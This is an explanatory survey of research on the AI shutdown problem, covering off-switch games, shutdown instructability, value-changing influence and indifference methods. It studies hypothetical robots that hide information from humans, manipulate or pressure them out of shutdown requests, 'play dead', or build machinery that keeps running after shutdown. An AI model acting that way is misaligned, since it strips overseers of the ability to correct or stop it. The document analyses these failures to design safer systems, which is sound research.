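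Designers could require the robot to wait every time. This lowers the payoff by 3/4 of a unit in the file-deletion game and by 1/6 of a unit in the variant where the human sees the full version number. But if the robot always waits, the human faces an ordinary decision problem, so extra information cannot leave her worse off. In the variant, seeing the full number would raise her payoff from 1 to 7/6.

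The model leaves out much that would affect this choice. The game lasts one round, the human is rational, and the robot can ask her without penalty, though a later section relaxes this last assumption. Both players know the rules and start with the same beliefs about the state. Finding the best pair of policies is computationally hard in general (NP-hard), so real people and robots may not find it. The paper does not establish how common such examples are in practice.

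### Hiding information from the human

So far the robot has affected the human's beliefs only through messages and its choice of when to wait. It may also be able to change what she sees. Emmons and colleagues call an action observation interference if the robot could have had the same effect on the world while giving her a more informative view of it. An earlier section described a robot that gave an error-prone human a short summary instead of a full manual, but Emmons and colleagues show that a robot that shares her payoff can have a reason to interfere even if she makes no mistakes.

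In one example, the human asks for a list of the available versions of a program. Some of them won't work with her other software, but only the robot knows which. It can't message her, but it can remove versions from the list. The robot's best policy is to remove the incompatible ones, and she then installs one of those that remain. She does better with the shorter list even if she doesn't know the robot edited it.

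If she does know the robot's policy, she also learns more from the shorter list than from the full one, because every version on it is both available and compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore distinguish between interfering with a single observation and following a policy that leaves her less informed overall. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids the second kind of interference. If the robot can send her unlimited messages, it doesn't need to interfere with single observations either, because it can tell her which versions work. They caution that reading messages takes time and that people may not understand them.

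The robot has more reason to interfere when it knows more. In the product-choice simulation described earlier, Emmons and colleagues also varied how many products the robot had private information about. When it had none, every product it hid from the human lowered the expected payoff. As it had private information about more products, it was worth hiding more of them, up to the point where the loss of the human's own information outweighed the benefit of the robot's.

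How the human interprets the robot's behaviour also matters. The full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* considers a human who draws no conclusions from being asked. This may be realistic, since experiments suggest that people who can't coordinate in advance reason only one or two steps ahead about each other. In the paper's example, the human sees the row, the robot sees the column, and all six combinations are equally likely.

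| The human sees | The robot sees A | The robot sees B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she sees the exact row, she allows the plan only in row 1, because row 2 is worth −0.5 on average. The robot always waits, and the expected payoff is 1/3. If she can tell only whether she is in row 3, she allows the plan in rows 1 and 2, which are worth 0.25 on average. The robot then waits in column A and switches itself off in column B, and the expected payoff rises to 1/2. A robot that could choose what to show her would therefore hide the difference between rows 1 and 2. It would not need to if she understood that it waits only in column A, because she would then allow the plan in row 2, and the expected payoff would be 1/2 even though she sees the exact row.

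The robot can also interfere to learn what the human wants. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, the human picks one of two computers to run a job on. The robot will later have to choose for her between a computer built for graphics processors and one built for ordinary processors, and it doesn't know which kind she prefers. Both computers on offer now are ordinary, so the robot couldn't learn her preference from her choice. It therefore makes one look like the graphics kind and watches which she picks.

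This robot's policy does leave the human less informed. The robot still has a reason to follow it when it can send her messages, but not when she can also tell the robot what she prefers. Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because a human who knows the policy can allow for it, so her beliefs will be uncertain but not systematically wrong. A human who doesn't know about the policy and takes the display at face value will think she has chosen a kind of computer that was never available.

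## A human who can be manipulated

When a robot hides information from the human, she still decides as well as she can with the information she has left. The robot may also be able to corrupt the decision itself, so that she asks it to carry on when she would be better off without it. Carey and Everitt built their model of shutdown for this case. In their model, the robot acts once before the human makes her request and once after.

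### A decision before the request

The model is a causal influence diagram, a chart of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first can affect the second. Some of the variables are the robot's decisions, and an arrow into a decision means that the robot has information about the variable at the other end when it decides. In a shutdown problem, the arrows form a path:

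first decision → request → second decision → shutdown → utility

The first decision stands for anything the robot does before the human speaks, such as explaining its plan, flattering her or wearing her down. This can affect whether she asks it to shut down or carry on. The robot hears her request and makes its second decision, whether to comply. That decision affects whether the robot shuts down, which affects the human's utility. Other arrows can skip steps. For example, the first decision may affect her utility directly if the robot does damage before anyone can stop it.

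Shutdown is a separate step on the path because a robot that decides to shut down may fail to do so. If the robot used its first decision to build helper programs that keep running, it has not shut down in the sense that matters to the human. The human may also be able to pull the plug, in which case her request causes the shutdown whatever the robot decides.

In the off-switch game, nothing the robot does affects the human's answer, so the first arrow is missing. Carey and Everitt include this arrow and let the human's request follow any rule, whether rational, noisy or open to manipulation. Their model has only one request, but it can represent one moment in a longer relationship if the first decision stands for everything the robot has done up to then.

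The diagram leaves out one kind of influence. A human who knows the robot's policy can respond to the policy as well as to the robot's actions, as she could in the file-deletion game. Carey (2024) notes in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that when another player responds strategically to an agent's policy, incentives can arise along routes the arrows do not show.

In the chatbot example, the human is equally likely to value the conversation or not. Continuing is worth +1 to her if she values it and −1 if she doesn't, and shutting down is worth 0. If the chatbot doesn't manipulate her, she asks it to stop exactly when she doesn't value the conversation. If it does manipulate her, she asks for the opposite of what she wants. The chatbot then either obeys her request or does the opposite.

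| First decision | Second decision | Payoff if she values the conversation | Payoff if she doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect her | Obey | +1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Manipulate her | Obey | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Respect her | Do the reverse | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Manipulate her | Do the reverse | +1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Carey and Everitt compare the top row, which they call respect-obey, with the bottom row, manipulate-invert. The two policies give the human the same payoff in every case, so a robot that cares only about that payoff has no reason to prefer either. The pressure described earlier made the human's answer less informative. This kind of manipulation leaves it fully informative, but only to a listener who knows to reverse it. The covariance between her approval and the value of carrying on changes sign but keeps the same magnitude.

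### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Three conditions together rule out the bad policies in the table, along with manipulate-invert.

A robot is obedient if it would be certain to shut down whenever the request was to shut down. This includes requests that the human would never make in practice, because obedience depends on what the robot would do if someone set the request directly.

As before, the human is vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever her information favours stopping. Whether it does depends on the true expected value, given that information, of what the robot will go on to do, even if she hasn't worked that value out. A vigilant human may also request shutdown when her information doesn't favour it, so someone who always requests shutdown is vigilant however little she knows.

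A robot is cautious if shutting it down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0, where 0 represents a neutral outcome.

A policy is called shutdown instructable if it is obedient, cautious and certain to keep the human vigilant. Such a policy never gives her negative expected utility. The possible situations can be grouped by what she can observe. In groups where continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks the robot to stop and an obedient robot does. In all other groups, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Her expected utility is therefore at least what it would be if the robot had always shut down, which caution guarantees is at least 0.

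Each condition rules out harmful behavior that the others would allow. The chatbot that respects the human and then does the reverse of what she asks leaves her vigilant and is harmless to switch off, but it disobeys, and she averages −1/2. She also averages −1/2 with the chatbot that manipulates her and then obeys, because she fails to request shutdown when she needs it.

To see why caution matters, suppose that the chatbot takes over the only copy of her business records. Shutting it down would now give her a utility of −3, while letting it run gives her −1, so a vigilant human lets it run. The chatbot would obey any request to stop, but it has made shutdown the worse option, and she is worse off than if she had never used it.

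Manipulate-invert fails only on obedience. The human technically remains vigilant, because this chatbot never continues when she would be better off without it, so she never needs to ask it to stop. A robot that had scrambled everything she said would therefore pass a test of vigilance alone.

### Shutting down at the right time without being told

Shutdown instructability requires a human who is always watching. Carey and Everitt therefore define a second property, shutdown alignment, for robots that must use their own judgement. A robot is shutdown aligned if it is certain to shut down whenever continuing would be worse for the human, given the information she has, whether or not she asks it to. Every shutdown-instructable policy is also shutdown aligned, and a policy that is both shutdown aligned and cautious never has a negative expected utility for her. Manipulate-invert is shutdown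 aligned because the chatbot works out what she values and acts on it.

Theorem 10 identifies circumstances in which an aligned robot has to listen to the human after all. It has four conditions:

- the robot does not simply shut down every time;
- its second decision settles whether it shuts down;
- it is cautious;
- it remains uncertain, in the sense that if the human might request shutdown or might fail to be vigilant, nothing the robot has seen rules out that shutdown is the better option.

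Under these conditions, an aligned policy must keep the human vigilant and comply with every shutdown request she makes. If the robot sometimes ignored a request or let her vigilance lapse, then by the last condition there would be some chance in every situation that she needed it to shut down. Since the robot does not always shut down, it would sometimes carry on when she needed it to stop, which an aligned robot never does.

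In this theorem, as in the original result about the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to follow the human. But here the robot must still be uncertain after everything it learns before its second decision, including her request. The manipulate-invert chatbot fails this condition because once it has decoded her request, it knows exactly what she values and can disobey her without any risk of being wrong.

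The conclusion also does not guarantee full obedience. The robot complies with the requests that occur under its policy, but it might ignore one that a vigilant human would have no reason to make.

### If she changed her mind

Manipulate-invert seems objectionable even though it serves the human perfectly. A test that the researcher Alexander Turner proposed in 2020 helps explain why. He asked what would happen if the human's values changed and she acted on the new ones. A policy is non-obstructive over a range of such changes if, after each of them, she does at least as well with the robot as she would if it shut down.

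Suppose the chatbot's human comes to resent being disobeyed, so that a conversation that continues after she asks to stop is worth −3 to her. The manipulate-invert chatbot gets her to ask for a stop exactly when she is enjoying herself, and then carries on. She now gets −3 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of −1.5, so she would be better off if it shut down. The respect-obey chatbot never overrides her, so she still gets 1/2.

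Turner thought that non-obstruction was the underlying reason to want corrigible machines, and Michael Dennis suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to get it. Theorem 14 largely supports this by showing that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if the human is still vigilant wherever she was vigilant before it.

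One direction follows from the earlier argument. An obedient robot stays obedient when the human's values change, and by assumption she stays vigilant, so she still does at least as well as if the robot had shut down. For the other direction, Carey and Everitt take a policy with some chance of a lapse, however small, and construct values under which that lapse is so bad that she would rather have had the robot off. For someone with enough at stake, a one-in-a-million chance that the robot talks her out of a shutdown she needs outweighs everything else the robot does.

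This is why the definition requires vigilance with probability one. That requirement makes the standard very hard to meet, and Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short of it.

The theorem covers only changes that preserve the human's vigilance, which is a substantial restriction. A human who grows fond of a robot may stop checking what it does, and the theorem then no longer applies to her. The theorem also does not require caution. Non-obstruction compares leaving the robot on only with shutting it down, so the chatbot that holds her business records satisfies the condition.

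### The influence that remains

Carey and Everitt's definition still allows a good deal of manipulation. The robot may influence the human's mood, her preferences, or her instructions about anything other than shutdown, as long as it does enough good to make up for the harm. Their example is a robot that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human has no reason to switch it off, because she is better off overall with it running.

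The robot may also manipulate the human into being vigilant, for instance by frightening her into pressing the button more often than she needs to. Researchers disagree about whether to forbid this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops Thornley's ban on causing shutdown requests, because a robot whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage a shutdown request.

Carey and Everitt also say that a cautious robot that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by withholding information. Their definition does not quite support this, because whether the human counts as vigilant depends on the information she has. In the +10/−10 example, a rational human who can tell whether the plan is good gets 6 on average. If the robot hides the evidence, letting the plan proceed is worth 2 on average given what she knows, so she counts as vigilant when she does so. This robot obeys, does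 her no harm if she switches it off, and never leaves her worse off on average than a robot that is always off. But it deprives her of 4 of the 6 units she could have had. By contrast, a robot that showed her the evidence and then pressured her into approving a bad plan would violate the definition.

The definition depends on what the robot does and what follows, not on what it is trying to do. Soares and colleagues asked for an agent that does not *attempt* to manipulate its programmers. A robot that tried to deceive the human and failed would breach their requirement but could still be shutdown instructable. One that accidentally distracted her at the wrong moment would meet their requirement but not be shutdown instructable. Carey draws a similar distinction between an incentive to influence something as a means to an end and a tendency to influence it as a side effect. A behavioural definition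 is easier to test because the tester does not need to see inside the robot, but the result holds only for the particular robot and human. The same chatbot might leave a sceptical engineer vigilant but not a lonely teenager.

Carey and Everitt also describe an algorithm that maximises an ordinary task reward subject to the three conditions, and it satisfies the definition whenever any policy can. But vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility, and a designer who could write that down could tell the robot to maximise it and would have much less use for a switch. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations that do not require it. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the human, interpretability tools might catch the robot lying to her, and penalties for large or irreversible effects could encourage caution. They also consider methods that make the robot indifferent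 to her request, which the next section covers, and give an example in which two of these methods still produce a robot that manipulates her.

Obedience does not depend on anyone's values, but it requires a definition of shutdown. Shutdown is easy to define for a machine that someone can unplug, but harder for a system that runs an electricity network, where a sudden stop would be dangerous, or for one that has handed its work to other systems.

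### A robot that decodes what it has distorted

An assistance-game robot seems to have less need of these conditions, because it maximises the human's payoff in the first place. Proposition 18 gives four conditions under which such a robot is shutdown aligned:

- by the time of its second decision, it knows the human's values for certain;
- its decision settles whether it shuts down;
- she never requests shutdown when carrying on would be better;
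- it knows everything she has observed.

Carey and Everitt suggest that this result, combined with Theorem 10, explains how an assistance game can lead a robot to follow shutdown requests. But the conditions of the two results cannot hold together, except in trivial cases such as a human who never has any reason to ask for shutdown. Theorem 10 applies only if the robot still sees some chance that shutdown is the better option. In Proposition 18, the robot knows the human's values and everything she has observed, so it already knows whether shutdown is better. It stops at the right time because it has nothing left to learn, and it could be a robot like the manipulate-invert chatbot.

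Carey and Everitt's Example 26 shows the danger of relying on such a robot. The human is equally likely to want shutdown, task 1 or task 2. A task is worth 1 to her if she wants it and −1 if she doesn't, and shutdown is worth 0. If the robot does not influence her, she says what she wants. A robot that does as she says earns 1 in two cases out of three and 0 in the other, for an average of 2/3.

If the robot manipulates her, her answer moves one place round the cycle. She says "task 1" when she wants shutdown, "task 2" when she wants task 1, and "shutdown" when she wants task 2. A robot that knows this can move her answer back one place and still do what she wants. Suppose manipulating her also adds a bonus of 0.01 whenever the robot performs a task. The robot then gets 2/3 × 1.01, or about 0.673, so it does slightly better by manipulating her and decoding her answer.

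Now suppose that manipulation moves her answer two places. The robot moves it back only one, so it gets her answer wrong every time. When she wants shutdown it performs task 1, when she wants task 1 it performs task 2, and when she wants task 2 it shuts down. The average payoff is about −2/3, so she would have done better with the robot switched off. Honest obedience earns 2/3 however manipulation would have distorted her answer, because it doesn't rely on any assumption about the distortion.

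| The robot's policy | Its model of the distortion is right | Its model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate, then decode | slightly over 2/3 | about −2/3 |
| Leave her alone and obey | 2/3 | 2/3 |

(The text of the paper describes the second human as someone who answers accurately even when manipulated, while the figure and its caption describe a different distortion. The decoding rule that the paper gives for her fits only the figure.)

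The bonus determines how confident the robot must be before it manipulates the human. With a bonus of 0.01, it must be more than 99.5% confident that it has the right distortion. The formula printed in the paper sets the bonus at 1, which raises the payoffs from manipulation to 4/3 if the robot is right and 0 if it is wrong. The robot then manipulates her as soon as it thinks one distortion is more likely than the other. In both versions, a robot with accurate beliefs would be making a good bet by the human's own standards. The risk comes from a robot that is confident and wrong, like the overconfident robot in the earlier pressure example. Observing her answer doesn't correct the robot's belief, because each distortion produces all three answers equally often.

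### Leaving the command out of the definition

A simpler definition says that a robot does not resist shutdown if it ends up switched off. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) call some states safe, meaning that the agent has shut down or handed over control and cannot go back. They count an agent as safe if it reaches such a state, either within some expected number of steps or with high enough probability. They ask whether an agent that is safe in testing stays safe when its surroundings change slightly.

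If agents that come close to maximising a known reward are safe in one environment, they are also safe in sufficiently similar ones, provided that they do not "play dead", that is, enter a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but that they can leave. Suppose that every policy within ε of the best possible reward reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best that does not play dead reaches a safe state in fewer than N + 1 steps on average. The condition is needed because an arbitrarily small change to the environment can create a state in which the agent can play dead, and so turn a safe agent into one that never shuts down.

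This definition does not include the human's request. Gunter and colleagues argue that an agent that doesn't resist shutdown will not deceive people to avoid it. But they acknowledge that their definition lets an agent resist for a time, including by inappropriately influencing the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later. A chatbot that must stop within an hour could spend the first fifty minutes talking the human out of pressing the button and still count as safe. Designers can shorten the time allowed, for example to five minutes. That limits how long the agent can influence the human, but also how much useful work it can do.

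Gunter and colleagues' definition lets them say how much a small change in the environment might weaken a safe agent's behaviour, which Carey and Everitt do not attempt. In exchange, Gunter and colleagues give up any guarantee that the human can stop the robot when she needs to.

### When the robot changes what she wants

So far, the robot could change what the human asked for but not what was good for her. Its influence therefore could not improve on the decisions of a rational, informed human, which are worth 6 in the +10/−10 example.

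Suppose the robot can change her tastes so that she would welcome the plan in either case. She then sincerely allows it, and it is worth 10 by her new values. By her old values it is worth only 2 on average, the same as if the robot had disabled the switch. She is not confused, ignorant or under pressure when she says yes, and she is vigilant by her new values, though not by her old ones. Theorem 14 covers changes in her values, but it treats them as exogenous and concerns only how the robot's policy would perform afterwards.

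Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, each of the robot's actions can change both the world and the human's "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects how she evaluates the robot's behaviour, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same action can be good according to one reward function and bad according to another.

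Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose robot can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob currently wants the robot never to do this, even if he comes to believe them. If he did come to believe them, he would want the robot to show him conspiracy theories all the time, even if he later stopped believing. No policy is best by both sets of values, a situation they call normatively ambiguous.

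Most people would side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. For example, the same numbers could also describe someone who dreads exercise until a trainer gets him started. The mathematics therefore cannot always determine which values should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing those values and find a weakness in each.

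| Whose values judge what the robot does | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The human's at each moment | It can pay to turn her into someone easier to please |
| Hers at the end | Any change can pay if she approves of the result |
| Hers at the start | She may be unable to change her mind, and can still end up miserable |
| Those she would have developed without the robot | The robot cannot help her improve on them, and may still push her away from them |
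| Hers at each moment, if the robot leaves their natural development unchanged | The robot may be able to do almost nothing |
| Hers now, ignoring the future | Some influence pays immediately, and the robot is less capable |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers must choose it, and the robot may still push her away from it |
| All the sets she could come to have, each of which must prefer the robot's policy to inaction | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

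Judging each moment by the values Bob has at that moment gives the robot a reason to convert him, even though it sounds respectful. The first exposure scores −100, because he still hates it, and each later one scores 100, so the robot's total is zero after two steps and positive from the third onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a human who has two possible sets of values and cannot return to the first after adopting the second. If she would be more satisfied in the long run after the change than she could ever be without it, a robot that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about.

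A robot that plans less far ahead has less to gain from such slow conversions, but it may fail to account for the later downsides of other kinds of influence. For example, clickbait gets attention immediately but later makes people distrust the recommendations, so a system that plans only one step ahead chooses it, while one that plans further ahead does not.

If we judge the robot's actions by Bob's final values, the robot has a reason to change his values even when it plans only one step ahead, because his earlier objections no longer count. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on people's ratings resembles this rule, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

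Scoring the robot by Bob's initial values looks safer because nothing he later comes to want can raise the score, but it can still give the robot a reason to stop his values from changing. If Bob is already a believer when the robot learns his values, the robot's best policy is to keep him one and pull him back if he starts to doubt. Asking him again from time to time might not help, because a Bob who has been kept a believer will say that he wants to stay one.

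A robot that serves a person's initial values can also change him in ways he will regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. Once he becomes one, he hates it. A robot that serves his original ambition urges him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though each step he spends as a poet is worth −10 by his new values.

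An off switch lets a human decide according to the values she has when she uses it. This protects her freedom to change her mind, but the robot she is deciding about may have produced her new values. If her original values decided instead, the robot couldn't affect the decision by changing her values, but it would sometimes have to disobey her. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food, and who later tells it to forget those instructions and order a burger. If she had asked it to refuse later requests to shut down, a robot that followed her original values would ignore the switch, while an obedient robot would shut down even if someone else had talked her into pressing it.

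The standard in the last row of the table does not require choosing between her earlier and later selves. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of values the human could come to have. A robot that meets this standard may still influence her, as a good tutor or therapist would. Non-obstruction also compares the robot with its absence under many sets of values. But it lets her requests change with her values, so an obedient robot can satisfy it by doing what she would ask under each set, whereas unambiguous desirability tests the same course of action under all of them. For Bob, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. In the off-switch game, a robot held to that standard would have to switch itself off whenever her possible selves disagreed as sharply as Bob's do.

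## Agents designed to plan as if they had no influence

A robot that accounts for how its behaviour affects the human's shutdown decision may find a reason to influence that decision. Designers can try to remove this reason with indifference methods, which alter the robot's objective so that it expects to gain nothing from making a shutdown command more or less likely. The human's decision is still not exogenous, because the robot can flatter, confuse or frighten her. But the robot plans as if this had no effect on what she commands.

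### Compensating the robot for a command

Armstrong's method, utility indifference, relies on a compensating reward. Arbital's online reference entry *Utility indifference* describes the aim using a switch that changes a robot's objective. The robot should want to keep the switch working, even if it can modify itself, but should not want to cause or prevent the switch's use.

In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the robot has a task reward that applies if no command comes and a shutdown reward that applies if one does. After a command, it also receives compensation that depends on its first action:

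compensation = E[task reward | no command] − E[shutdown reward | command]

The first term gives the robot the utility it would have expected without the shutdown command, so it has no reason to prevent the command. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause the command. A fixed amount would not work for long, because the robot's prospects change. For example, a robot that started out indifferent and then won the lottery would have more to lose from a shutdown and would try to avoid one.

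When a command arrives, the robot's first action has already settled the compensation. The robot can then affect only its shutdown reward, so it shuts down. Before that, it expects to earn the same amount whether or not a command comes. Its score for any first action is therefore

E[task reward | no command]

The robot chooses its first action exactly as if it had only the task reward and was certain that no shutdown command would come, so it will not give up any task reward to make that command more or less likely.

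### Machines that do not stop

A robot that plans as if no shutdown command will come has no reason to prepare for one. Soares and colleagues imagine a robot that runs a construction project and writes the software for its heavy machinery. Suppose the project is worth 100, or 99 if the robot makes the machines respond to that command. After a command, the shutdown reward is 0 if the machines halt and −1,000 if they keep going.

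| Software | Task reward without a command | Shutdown reward | Compensation | Total after a command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can be stopped | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Machines cannot be stopped | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The robot writes the software that cannot be stopped, because the compensation offsets the whole penalty. Theorem 6 in the paper shows that it would do so no matter how large the penalty or how small the saving. The robot itself still obeys the shutdown command, but the machines it has built keep running.

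Soares and colleagues consider this flaw hard to fix because the method relies on the refund to balance the two cases. They note that Armstrong's own version avoids the flaw, but that a robot built that way still acts as if it had false beliefs and so takes bad gambles.

### Arranging when the command comes

Utility indifference also leaves the robot with a reason to influence the command. In another example from Soares and colleagues, the robot gets a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected reward is 5. But it can build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected task reward given no command is 10, and the robot builds the arm even though doing so doesn't make heads more likely.

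If the human tends to shut the robot down after news the robot considers good, the robot has a reason to change that tendency. If the robot cannot reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive after bad news so that the human presses the button.

The covariance from the original off-switch game shows what is going on. Let π now be the probability that the human lets the robot continue in a given situation, and R the task reward there. Then

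E[R | no command] = E[R] + Cov(π, R) / E[π]

Utility indifference removes the robot's reason to change how often the human gives the shutdown command. The robot still has a reason to change the situations in which she gives it, because the score rises if she stops the robot when R is low.

If R matches her interests, this can be helpful. In the +10/−10 example, a rational human who decides without pressure allows only good plans, so the robot scores 10. Under half pressure she also allows half of the bad plans and the score falls to 5, so the robot doesn't pressure her. But if a sign error makes R equal to −U, the robot scores −10 without pressure and −5 with it, so it pressures her. It would score higher still if it could get her to allow only the plans that harm her.

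### Setting the command by intervention

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might stop the robot from managing the news in this way. Causal indifference takes that approach. The robot asks how well its policy would do if someone set the command directly, whatever the human had been about to say. Carey and Everitt write its score as

E[task reward | do(no command)] + E[shutdown reward | do(command)]

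where "do" marks a value set from outside. The robot in the coin example now gains nothing from the arm, because forcing the button to stay unpressed tells it nothing about the coin.

Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, shows how to get nearly the same objective from a hidden mechanism attached to the button. The mechanism usually does nothing, but on rare occasions it jams the button so that nobody can press it, and equally rarely it presses the button itself. The robot sees whether the button goes down but not why, and its reward counts only when the mechanism acts. Pushing the button makes no difference on those occasions, so the robot has no reason to push it or to stop others from pushing it. Until the button can be pressed, the robot tries to do well by both objectives by gathering resources and putting off important decisions until it knows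 which objective applies.

Causal indifference also fixes the problem with the construction machinery. Machines that can be stopped score 99 + 0 = 99, and machines that cannot be stopped score 100 − 1,000 = −900. The robot now prepares for a command, but the weight it gives to a command does not depend on how likely one is. In this example, it would give up almost 1,000 units of task reward to make the machines stoppable, even if the chance of a command were one in a million. Designers can choose other weights. In Taylor's version, putting nearly all the weight on the jammed button gives a form of utility indifference.

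Taylor identifies two problems. First, the robot will make bad bets. Suppose the human tries to press the button one time in ten, and the robot's task is to make money. Only cases in which the button stays up, even if she pushes it, count towards this task. The robot would therefore pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if she pushes the button and it fails to move. The ticket is nearly worthless, because the button almost always works.

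The other problem is more dangerous. If the button jams, people who want the robot off will try something else, such as bombs in Taylor's example. The robot plans as if the button will jam, so although it has no motive to influence whether people press it, it has a strong motive to influence what they would do if it failed, for instance by manipulating them in advance so that they won't resort to bombs. Taylor attributes both problems to the robot ignoring nearly everything that is likely to happen, and is unsure whether any indifference method can avoid them.

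### Blocking one path

Carey and Everitt describe causal indifference as a special case of a path-specific objective, an idea that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt developed in 2022. A robot with a path-specific objective ignores the effects of its actions along chosen paths in a causal diagram. In Carey and Everitt's diagram of the shutdown problem, a causally indifferent robot ignores the arrow from its first decision to the human's request. It still counts every effect that reaches its reward by another route.

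The robot's first decision still affects whether the human asks it to shut down, but designers make the robot ignore this effect when it plans.

Carey and Everitt draw utility indifference in the same way, with the imagined request fixed at "carry on". Their diagram is accurate when nothing else links the request to the task reward. In the coin example, the toss affects both, and a robot that draws inferences from the absence of a command can still gain by strengthening the link between them.

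### What the guarantees assume

Carey and Everitt prove that each method works under certain conditions. Proposition 16 covers utility indifference, and assumes that:

- if the robot's first decision is the best one for its task given no command, the human stays vigilant;
- after any such decision, the robot is still able to obey;
- whatever the robot does, she might or might not give the command;
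- shutting down never leaves her with negative expected utility.

If the penalty for failing to shut down is large enough, the robot obeys every command the human gives, keeps her vigilant and is cautious. Carey and Everitt call this weak shutdown instructability, because the robot might still ignore a command that she would never give in practice.

Under Proposition 17, causal indifference guarantees full shutdown instructability if two conditions hold. The best policies under the method must keep the human vigilant and be cautious once the penalty is large enough, and at least one obedient policy must exist. The guarantee no longer requires the robot to be able to obey after every decision that suits its task, because causal indifference gives it a reason to choose a decision that preserves this ability. The robot also obeys commands the human would never give, because its score includes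 its response to a command imposed from outside rather than chosen by the human.

The penalty may have to be very large. The proof of Proposition 17 requires it to exceed twice the best achievable task reward divided by the probability that a disobedient policy fails to shut down when commanded. If the best task reward is 10 and some policy disobeys one command in a million, the penalty must exceed 20 million.

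Both propositions depend mostly on the condition that the human stays vigilant once the methods remove the robot's motive to influence her. She may not stay vigilant if the robot influences her as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

### Manipulation for a small bonus

In Carey and Everitt's Example 25, the robot can influence the human's shutdown decision. The human is equally likely to want shutdown or not. She asks for shutdown exactly when she wants it, unless the robot manipulates her, in which case she may fail to ask. Manipulating her also adds γ to the task reward, whether or not she asks for shutdown. For example, a real assistant might flatter people because flattery gets them to share more useful information, and the flattery might also make them less willing to switch the assistant off.

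A robot with utility indifference plans as if no command will come. Manipulating the human then adds γ to its score compared with leaving her alone, so it manipulates her and afterwards does as she says. A robot with causal indifference follows the same policy, which gives it the highest possible score, γ + 1 + β, where β is the weight on the shutdown part. Neither robot ever disobeys, but when the human wants shutdown and the manipulation stops her from asking for it, the robot carries on and her utility is −4. Her average utility is −1/4, which is worse than if the robot had shut down. Neither robot's score penalizes manipulation, so the result is the same however small γ is.

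Correcting the task reward to include the harm to the human would not necessarily help a robot with causal indifference. Suppose that in the +10/−10 example the human is rational and informed, and the task reward equals her true payoff. Suppose also that half pressure, which makes her allow half of the bad plans, adds 0.01 to the value of any plan that runs. The last column leaves out the shutdown part of the score, which is the same in both rows.

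| The robot's first decision | The human's true average payoff | Score under utility indifference | Score under causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Apply half pressure | 4.01 | 5.01 | 2.01 |

The robot with causal indifference presses her to gain 0.01, which lowers her payoff by almost 2. It values a plan as if someone else had forced the approval, so her judgement adds nothing to the plan's score. It plans as if her decision were a chance event, like the coin flip that removed the incentive to defer in the original game. It obeys her because its objective rewards shutting down on command, but it has no reason to help her decide well. It would withhold a clear explanation if giving one reduced the task reward by even 0.01.

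An ordinary assistance-game robot with the same correct reward would expect 6 from leaving her alone and 4.01 from pressing her, so it would leave her alone. Causal indifference removes this good reason for restraint as well as the bad reasons to interfere. It helps if the task reward has a sign error. The ordinary robot would then press her even without a bonus, because it would want her to allow more of the plans she should stop. The robot with causal indifference would score −2 either way, so it would have no reason to press her.

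### Making vigilance a constraint

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm, constrained optimisation, forbids these side effects directly. The robot maximises its task reward, but only over shutdown-instructable policies. In the table above, 40% of plans are bad, and under half pressure she would allow half of them, so her vigilance would lapse 20% of the time. The constraint therefore rules out half pressure, however large the bonus.

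The main objection is that the algorithm needs the human's true utility function as input, and the designers wanted a shutdown command partly because they might get that function wrong. Carey and Everitt accept that this makes the algorithm an unsatisfactory solution. They reply that the definition gives designers a precise target for approximate methods, such as debate between AI advisers. They add that even with the right utility function, the constraints could still help protect a human who later changes her mind.

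The robot can apply the constraints without knowing the whole function. To check vigilance, it only has to know whether continuing would be better or worse than stopping, given what the human can observe. It doesn't need to know by how much, or how she would rank different tasks. But this doesn't help with an error like the one in Carey's faulty robot. That robot's formula implies that stopping is never better, so it would count the human as vigilant even if it had talked her out of every command. The obedience constraint would still hold, because it doesn't depend on her values.

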